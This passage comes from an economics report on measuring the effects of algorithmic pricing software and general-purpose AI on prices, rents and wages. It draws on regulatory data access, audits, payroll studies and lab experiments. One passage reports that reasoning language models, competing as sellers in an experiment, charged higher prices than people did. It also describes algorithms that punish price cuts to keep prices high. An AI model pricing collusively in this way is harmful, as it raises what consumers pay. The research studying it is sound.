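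Gasoline differs from most of what people and firms buy because everyone sees the same posted price, the product barely varies, and a station's rival may be across the road. In trade between businesses, a seller often quotes each customer a separate price, and the FTC's staff found tools that can produce such a quote in milliseconds. A supplier that can't see its rivals' quotes can't match them, so software may do little to soften competition there. It might instead help the supplier charge each customer as much as that customer will pay.

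Studying only markets with public prices can therefore give a badly wrong average. Suppose adoption is equally common everywhere, but software raises prices by 3% where sellers can see one another's prices and has no effect elsewhere. If markets with visible prices make up a tenth of spending, the true average increase is 0.3%. Applying the result from one of those markets, such as gasoline, to the whole economy would give an estimate of 3%. If software instead raises prices more where they are hidden, the estimate would be too low.

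Publishing prices may also change how the software behaves. Clark and Ershov point out that price disclosure in Germany, France and Spain gives pricing algorithms data to train on and lets them monitor rivals perfectly. But Germany's five largest fuel companies were already watching each other. The Bundeskartellamt told the Center for Data Innovation that all five had used systems that let them react promptly to price changes. The public data probably made more difference to smaller sellers and software vendors.

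The data may have become less useful to drivers over time. In February 2025 the Bundeskartellamt (2025) warned that frequent price changes made it harder for drivers to compare stations. The limit of one price increase a day, in force since April 2026, should make comparison easier. Rengier and Preetz (2026) explain in *Tackling High Fuel Prices* that stations must still report their prices in real time.

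Publishing data after a delay would protect competition with little harm to research. Month-old data are nearly as good for a study but almost useless to a program trying to match a price cut. Drivers need current prices, though, and a program can read anything that drivers can. A delay would work better for data on sales volumes and software use, which drivers don't need.

### Compulsory information orders

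Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) used this power to start an inquiry into personalised prices and pay. The orders went to JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). The companies have 45 days to reply, until around 12 December. Those that employ gig workers must also describe how they adjust each worker's pay.

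Researchers got little from the FTC's previous study. In July 2024 the agency ordered eight companies that supplied pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey, to provide information. Its staff published preliminary summaries in January 2025, with references to company documents blacked out. Andrew Ferguson, who then became chair, closed the study and said he would not release the full findings. The FTC now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" because it had questioned middlemen.

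The new orders are a clear improvement because they go to the companies that set the prices. But they concern prices that differ from person to person, so the inquiry largely excludes software that tracks rivals' prices and sets the same price for everyone, as at German gasoline stations. The law also allows but does not require the FTC to publish what it learns, and the agency releases only aggregated or anonymised information where trade secrets are at stake. Even a monthly table of average list prices and average prices paid in each industry would help economists correct scraped data.

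The House Oversight Committee (2026) is running its own investigation and wrote to Instacart and Uber in March. It can publish their answers, but researchers have no right to see them.

### Disclosure laws

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires a notice when an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price. Sellers face penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026).

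Independent researchers can use the notice because anyone who is shown it can record it. A program that checked shops' websites every day could record when the notice first appeared, so researchers wouldn't have to infer adoption from changes in pricing behaviour. This would work only for sellers that began personalising prices after the law took effect, because those already doing so all had to post the notice at the same time. Cautious sellers may also post the notice where prices don't vary, and it doesn't show what other customers paid.

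New York may soon replace this approach with a ban. In June 2026 its legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would prohibit prices based on personal data but allow other dynamic pricing with a modified notice. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that New York City's council passed a similar ban in November, a month after Seattle's became law. Bans give researchers clear dates for comparing prices before and after, but they would still need to know what individual customers paid.

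The FTC proposed in August to treat some personalised pricing as deceptive or unfair, according to Skadden's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The policy could push more companies to disclose such pricing, but it would not give researchers access to any data.

Courts may narrow these laws. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, argued that New York's notice requirement violates the constitutional right to free speech. It lost in the district court and appealed. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) defends the law.

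Two other rulings went against regulators. On 29 September 2026 a federal judge blocked part of New York's ban on rent-setting software while RealPage's lawsuit continues. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) reports that the judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech but called the decision a "close call". The order makes New York's ban much less useful for studying what happens to rents when landlords stop using the software.

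Law360's *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says* reports that in August an appeals court rejected a New York City law that would have made delivery apps share customer data with restaurants. Companies could cite the ruling to resist a law that made them hand over sales records, although the case did not concern researchers.

### European rules on data access

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Amazon and Booking.com. The detailed procedure has been in force since October 2025. Applicants must disclose their funding and be independent of commercial interests.

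Under the law, researchers must study a "systemic risk". The list of these risks includes consumer protection but not high prices, so a pricing study would have to qualify as consumer protection research. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. The law does not cover gasoline stations or landlords, and the EU's Data Act is little help with them because it mostly concerns data from connected devices.

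The most relevant law for wages is the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires delivery and ride-hailing platforms to tell workers and their representatives about the main factors in automated pay decisions. Researchers benefit only if the workers or representatives share what they learn, as British Uber drivers shared their trip records.

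### Audits and subpoenas

An auditor with access to RealPage's code and data could find out whether the software recommends competitive or coordinated rents. Calder-Wang and Kim could not find this out because they lacked that access. They suggest that authorities use tests like theirs to decide when to investigate further.

An auditor could also run the software twice for the same building, once with competitors' private data and once without. If the recommended rent were $1,525 with the data and $1,500 without them, the data would account for $25. This test needs no comparison group and has no sampling error. But it holds other buildings' rents fixed, so it misses any further increase that occurs once competing landlords also receive higher recommendations.

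Clark and Ershov suggest testing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flagging any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. But competing firms also respond to price cuts. In Brown and MacKay's two-shop example, the fast shop's most profitable reply to a price of $14 is $12, which earns it $1,440 a week. A program that drops to $10 earns $1,400. Giving up $40 makes sense if it discourages the rival from cutting again, so a cut deeper than the most profitable one is a warning sign. But a learning program may behave differently after the test, so regulators would have to repeat it.

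Better records would make audits easier. Clark and Ershov describe a 2018 proposal from Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government. If evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, firms that broke competition law might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed. That would give firms a reason to log every recommendation their algorithms make.

Independent researchers rarely see subpoenaed material. Courts often seal it if it is commercially sensitive, and economists who work for either side usually have to keep it confidential. Lawyers often select what becomes public to support their case, but economists can still learn things from it that they could not learn by scraping. For example, McQuade cites the Justice Department's allegation that RealPage uses competitors' data to set a floor for each property and never recommends a rent below it.

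### A census of pricing software

Clark and Ershov want competition authorities in Germany and elsewhere to take a census, which would mainly show whether gasoline margins rise because competitors use the same program or because they use different programs that each learn to avoid competition. If competitors use the same program, a regulator might restrict what one vendor can do for competing stations, but that would not help if they use different programs.

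In the simplest version, each station would report which pricing program it uses, when it started using it, and whether it can override the program's price. Researchers could then check the inferred adoption dates that the German study relies on. Asking vendors for their customer lists would also reveal wrong answers from stations.

The burden on stations is a weak objection in this market, because they already report their prices to the government. If 15,000 stations each spent 15 minutes a year on the form, that would take 3,750 hours, or about as many as two people work in a year. A census of every industry would take far more time.

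*Trade secrets* are a more serious concern, because a vendor's rivals would like to have its customer list. Publishing the answers could also harm competition, since a station would have less reason to cut its price if it knew its neighbour's software would match every cut. The authority could instead keep the answers confidential and let approved researchers link them to prices in a secure facility.

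*Privacy* matters less for station records than for customer records, though some stations belong to individuals. A study of personalised prices would need data on what each person bought and paid, which can reveal their health or income. Researchers could often use coded identities and broad groups of customers instead, but they would lose some detail.

Defining pricing software may be harder than any of these. Germany's five largest fuel companies had price-monitoring systems before the public data existed, so under a loose definition they might all count as early adopters. The Bank of England survey that Lombardelli and Patel report partly avoids this problem by asking separately about fixed rules, algorithms that respond to the market, and personalised prices. If the Bank repeated those questions every year and linked the answers to official price records, economists would have approximate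 adoption dates for much of the British economy.

### Studies with a sponsor

Vendors, landlords, tenants' lawyers and campaign groups have reasons to pay for research on pricing software. Even if no one falsifies data, a sponsor can skew the evidence by choosing which studies to publish. Suppose the software has no effect on prices and a vendor commissions ten independent studies, each with a standard error of 1 percentage point. On average, the lowest of the ten estimates will show a price cut of about 1.5%. If the vendor publishes only that one, readers will see a misleading result from a competent study. Researchers can guard against this by registering their methods in advance and securing the right to publish whatever they find.

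Vendors' claims call for similar caution. Clark and Ershov find it reassuring that their estimate for gasoline margins is in line with the profit gains that software vendors advertise. This is weak support for the estimate, because vendors want to impress customers and profits can rise without higher prices. A vendor accused of raising prices has an incentive to play down the same gains.

In a lawsuit, experts for the two sides often work from the same confidential records, so their estimates differ mostly because of their methods and assumptions. Finding the assumption that matters most is therefore useful. For rents, the gap between $25 and $70 a month came mainly from different assumptions about how many departing tenants were likely to move to another apartment building.

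Funding alone is a poor reason to dismiss a study. A real-estate centre at the University of Pennsylvania's business school supported Calder-Wang and Kim's research, which reached a conclusion many landlords would dislike. A result that goes against a sponsor's interests is more credible, but it still depends on the same assumptions about costs.

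## Applying these methods to more capable AI

Pricing software at a gasoline station does one job, while a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can suggest prices, write advertisements, answer customers and plan stock. A firm's staff may well start using the AI model before any manager decides to adopt it. Economists can still compare users with non-users, but most of the conditions for a trustworthy comparison are harder to meet. The best studies so far cover pay and employment rather than prices.

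### What changes when one tool does many jobs

Adoption dates are less staggered for general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone at once in November 2022. Firms still differ in how soon and how heavily they use such models, but their adoption is hard to date. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers about chatbots without recording when each person began using them. They doubt that a start date would help much, since people usually increase their use gradually.

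Estimates of AI use also depend on who counts as a user. In the Census Bureau's latest survey, 25.0% of US establishments used AI, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Since November 2025, the survey has asked about AI in any business function. Before then it asked only about producing goods or services, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), so the older figures are not comparable. The choice of unit matters even more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that AI was used by about 18% of firms at the end of 2025 but by 41% of workers. Weighting firms by employment raises the 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. A price index would ideally use the share of sales made by firms that use AI in pricing, which none of these surveys measures.

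Workers who don't use AI chatbots are becoming scarce and atypical. In the 11 occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard studied, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where the employer did nothing to promote it. Where the employer encouraged use, bought a chatbot and trained staff, 93% had. The other 7% may distrust the technology or do work it can't help with, which would make them poor controls. AI also affects some non-users. About 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot said AI had given them extra work, mostly from dealing with students who used one.

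The tool also keeps improving, so early and late adopters get different treatments. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, cite a rise from 4.4% to 71.7% in AI's score on software-engineering tests between 2023 and 2024 alone. Suppose that each year's model has a larger effect on prices, and that experience with it makes no difference:

| Effect on the firm's prices | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
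|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that starts in 2024 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Firm that starts in 2026 | | | 4% |

The effect averaged by time since adoption is 2.5% in the first year, 2% in the second and 4% in the third. Neither firm learned anything, but these averages could be mistaken for a setback followed by rapid learning. Averages by calendar year are 1%, 2% and 4%, which correctly track the changes in the model. The estimators for staggered adoption can recover each number in the table if suitable controls exist, but none predicts the effect of next year's model.

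AI can change a firm's costs and products at the same time as its prices. Lenzu expects it to affect production costs, the pass-through of those costs and firms' expectations together. Suppose an accountant charges $1,000 for a tax return that costs $800 to prepare. AI cuts the cost to $600, and competition would lower the price to $800. If AI also helps accountants avoid undercutting one another, the price might fall only to $900. A comparison with accountants who don't use AI would show the 10% price cut but not the $100 overcharge. If the AI-assisted return also comes with better advice, the two prices are for different services.

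When many firms rely on the same model, a sample of thousands of firms may contain only a few independent cases. If an update makes one popular model recommend prices 1% higher, all of its users may raise prices that week. Researchers who treat those firms as separate observations will be far too confident in their results, as with the German gasoline brands. Lenzu worries that such "model monocultures" in finance could make many institutions err together.

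Firms may also change their behavior before they adopt AI. TechInformed, citing a study by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that in late 2025 just over 20% of American businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. A firm that can predict its own adoption this well may stop hiring junior workers months ahead, in which case the data from before adoption already include part of the effect.

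### How large an effect has to be before anyone can see it

Suppose the share of firms using AI rises from 25% to 35% in a year, these firms account for an equal share of sales, and AI changes their prices by 2%. The average price then changes by 0.10 × 2%, or 0.2%, which is about one month of US inflation at the 2025 rate.

A ten-point rise in AI use within a year would be fast but possible. The Census figure has risen by about seven points since the end of 2025. In six months, 28.2% of firms expect to be using AI, only 3.2 points more than now, but the current share is 2.3 points above what firms predicted six months ago. The 2% price change is harder to defend, because many of these firms never use AI to set prices. If only a fifth of the new users did, the average price would change by 0.04%.

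To judge whether 0.2% is detectable, suppose a sector's price growth typically strays from its usual rate by 2 percentage points a year. (Fuel and fresh food stray much further.) The effect is then a tenth of the ordinary variation. A researcher could compare sectors where adoption rose by ten points with sectors where it did not rise at all. To have an 80% chance of finding the effect at the 5% level, the standard error must be no more than 0.2 / 2.8, or about 0.07 points. With *n* independent sectors in each group, it is

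2 × √(2/*n*),

so *n* has to be nearly 1,600. A consumer price index has a few hundred categories in total.

Waiting helps somewhat. If the gap in adoption widens by ten points every year for five years, the effect grows to 1% while the accumulated noise grows only to about 4.5 points, so 314 sectors in each group would be enough. But the two groups would have to stay on parallel trends for all five years.

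Comparing individual firms is much easier, because users and non-users differ by the full 2%. Even if a firm's price growth typically varies by 10 percentage points in a year, about 390 users and 390 non-users are enough to detect that difference. Researchers will therefore find relative effects long before they can find effects on a sector's average price.

### Chatbots and pay in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard have come closest to a standard adopter comparison for general-purpose AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in occupations such as software development, marketing, law and teaching. They linked the answers to monthly government records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

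Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had no encouragement and didn't use chatbots, while users without encouragement earned 4% more. Both premiums existed before November 2022, so chatbots did not cause them. The difference-in-differences estimates are close to zero, and the researchers rule out average effects on earnings larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily users or people who reported saving over an hour a day.

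The 2% limit depends on one modelling choice. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT, so the main estimates subtract a separate trend for users. If chatbots raised pay slowly and steadily, that trend would absorb some of the effect, as Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge when discussing job changes. Their month-by-month estimates omit the trend and rule out effects above 3%.

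The survey also reached only people who still worked in these occupations in mid-2024, so it missed anyone AI had already displaced. The researchers therefore used the records to follow whole workplaces, including staff who had left. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change their employment, wage bills or hiring relative to others, even for early-career workers.

By the end of 2024, chatbot users did differ from non-users in one outcome. They were working more hours in occupations they had recently entered, by about 4% of a full-time job. Chatbots may help people change careers, or people who have just changed careers may use chatbots because they need more help. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched occupations than for other employed Danes, but too few users switched to raise the average.

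These comparisons cancel out any effect that AI had on users and non-users alike, which is again the missing intercept. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that this shared effect must be small. In their model of the labour market, adopters affect other workers only by changing their own hiring or pay, and they changed neither. The 11 occupations' share of all Danish hours and earnings also stayed at about 20%. This is a good argument against spillovers from adopters, but it is weaker if employers everywhere, including non-adopters, held back in anticipation of AI.

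### Young workers in American payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations instead of adopters. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, divide them into five groups, and track each group's employment using payroll records from the company ADP. The sample has 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and runs to June 2026.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups after November 2022 and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes from fewer new hires rather than more departures.

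Base pay barely differs by exposure to AI. Average pay could mislead, because if firms stop hiring junior workers, those who remain are more experienced and earn more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at new hires and at people who stayed with the same firm, and found only small differences. Their data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in AI-exposed jobs.

They call the results descriptive rather than causal, and their own checks show why. These are estimates of the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, from firms in the data since 2018. An asterisk marks an estimate that differs from zero at the 5% level:

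| Differences between occupations that the estimate adjusts for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9* |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8* |
| Working from home | −15.2* |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. Either something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university. In the second case, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

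The occupations were not on parallel trends before ChatGPT either. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points relative to the others up to mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 put exposed jobs below their original relative position.

The most worrying finding is that the AI employment gap for young workers from 2022 to 2024 was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the national American Community Survey, where it could easily be zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised survey weights.

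Government employment records give some support to the payroll results. *You’re (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state.

### The interest-rate objection

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the same pattern to the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their argument rests on public events and job advertisements. Advertisements for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Fed began its steepest series of rate increases in forty years and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional services, which the two economists consider especially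 sensitive to borrowing costs, compared with fewer than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

They also explain why only young workers would appear to suffer. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and nobody is hired or fired for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Every older group stays the same size because younger workers age into it.

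Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates peaked. This is a strong point, even allowing for ageing. A one-year hiring freeze would keep the youngest group a quarter smaller for three more years because of the missing cohort, but the group would stop shrinking once hiring recovered.

They also reply that adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity leaves the estimate almost unchanged, as the table shows. This reply is less convincing because they measure sensitivity from episodes before 2020 that mostly affected producers of goods. The measure may be a poor guide to how software firms and banks responded in 2022.

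*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) finds that interest-rate shocks up to 2023 may account for as much as a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment by mid-2025, but finds no evidence that they explain the sharp drop in new hires. Interest rates are therefore probably one cause, and AI or anything else that distinguishes these jobs could account for the rest.

The Danish results cast more doubt on AI as the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard also found fewer young people in exposed occupations, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots, as it should have been if chatbots were replacing junior workers there. The two studies could both be right, because the Danish records end in 2024, when models were much weaker, and because employers may have cut junior hiring in anticipation of what AI would do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list anticipation, poor measurement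 and firms' reasons for adopting among the weaknesses of comparing adopters with non-adopters.

Workers' expectations could also affect wages. In a survey by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, American workers estimated, on average, a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. AI users and non-users gave similar estimates. If that fear makes both groups accept smaller raises, AI would lower wages everywhere, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the effect.

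### People who can overrule the algorithm

Laboratory experiments avoid these problems by assigning the tool at random. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, 300 people played sellers competing in pairs. Each pair served 60 simulated buyers, who would pay up to 4 and bought from the cheaper seller. One group set prices themselves, another could let an algorithm set them for a whole game, and a third could follow or override the algorithm's suggestions.

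The algorithm had learned to charge 4. If the other seller undercut it, it charged 1 until both sellers had charged 1 in the same round, then went back to 4. When both charged 4, each earned 120 a round. A seller who charged 3 instead won every buyer and earned 180, but earned only 30 in the next round, when both charged 1. That seller made 210 over the two rounds, compared with 240 for staying at 4.

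People undercut the algorithm, and those who could override its suggestions did so repeatedly. Between 45% and 86% of people chose to use the algorithm. The share was higher when they could override it, but fell as they gained experience. By the last of five games, prices were highest in the group that had no algorithm.

Participants in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* wrote pricing rules on a dashboard like those for Amazon merchants and could not intervene once a game began. Most changes to the dashboard, such as adding ready-made rules or a short warning about price wars, raised prices. Prices were highest on average when the dashboard supplied a rule that copies the rival's price. Adding advice from a language model did not raise prices further. The increases came mainly from higher opening prices and more forgiving rules.

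The researchers then had language models compete without people. Models that reason before they answer charged substantially more than the human participants, while models that don't reason charged low prices. The effect of AI on prices may therefore depend on how much control people keep, and could change quickly if they stop checking what the AI does.

Neither experiment measures how large that effect would be in a real market. Both had only two sellers, no production costs, and buyers who bought the same total amount at any price up to a limit, all of which make high prices easier to sustain. Participants also had less at stake than a landlord or a merchant does. Landlords reportedly accept most of their software's recommendations, so they may override it at a different rate than participants did in the laboratory. A repricing company could test the defaults directly by randomly assigning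 different ones to new merchants.

### Designs that still work

| Design | Includes local rivals' reactions? | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure measured before release | Partly | Relative effect on exposed jobs or sectors |
| Rollout or random offers, firm by firm | No | Relative effect on firms with access |
| Rollout or random offers, market by market | Yes | Effect on a whole market |
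| Outage of one model | Partly | Short-run relative effect |
| Ban in some places | Yes | Effect of removal on a whole market |
| Earlier release in some countries | Yes | Close to an economy-wide effect |

*Exposure measured before release* suits a tool that arrives everywhere at once, because researchers don't need to know who adopted it. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, score college majors by the jobs their graduates used to take, so later adoption cannot influence the scores. Economists could rank sectors the same way and compare their prices. Scores based on actual use are riskier. One measure in the payroll study comes from conversations with the chatbot Claude in 2025, when firms had already reorganised some jobs. Even scores fixed in advance cannot separate the tool's effects from those of interest rates or education, which may affect exposed jobs differently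 from other jobs.

A staged rollout restores the staggered adoption dates. It works best when the company chooses the order for technical reasons, and badly when it starts with its keenest customers. Employers create similar variation when they set different policies. In Denmark, a firm's age, size, productivity and similar traits explain only 1.3% of the within-occupation variation in whether firms encourage chatbot use. That suggests the firms' choices were fairly arbitrary, though managers may differ in ways the records don't capture. Humlum and Vestergaard still found an effect on earnings of about zero when they relied only on differences in employers' policies.

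In a trial that makes *random offers of access*, people without an offer can often use AI anyway. If an offer raised use from 41% to 76%, the rates for unencouraged and encouraged workers in the Danish survey, it would change the behaviour of only 35% of the sample. A 1% pay rise for those people would raise average pay by only 0.35%, and detecting it would take about eight times as many participants as in a trial with perfect compliance. Humlum and Vestergaard cite an experiment with Microsoft's Copilot in which the uptake of random offers depended heavily on the firm, so a trial at a few enthusiastic companies would not represent the rest.

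*Outages* are useful because no firm chooses when they happen. Suppose one provider's model fails for six hours while a competitor's keeps running. If prices set by the first provider's users freeze or drift relative to those set by the competitor's users, the model was influencing them. But a shop that reprices once a day would show no change, and employers don't change salaries within hours. An outage also doesn't undo the changes AI has already made to staff, contracts and habits. Outages are therefore better for finding out who relies on a model than for measuring the model's effect on price levels.

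*Legal bans* last longer, and researchers can compare places with and without one, as with the bans on rent-setting software. The effects of a ban on general-purpose AI would be harder to interpret, because it would remove the cost savings along with any effect on competition. Employers' own bans are too rare to be much use. About 6% of employers in the Danish survey prohibit chatbots, often where data are sensitive or mistakes have serious consequences.

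Measuring the economy-wide effect requires comparing whole economies. If an AI model became available in some countries a year before others, researchers could compare their inflation rates. Suppose that inflation in two similar countries typically differs by 1 percentage point for unrelated reasons. Detecting an effect of 0.2 percentage points would then take nearly 200 pairs of countries, or almost 400 countries, which is about twice as many as exist. By the same calculation, detecting an effect of 2 percentage points would take only two pairs, but that is too few to show that the countries were otherwise alike.
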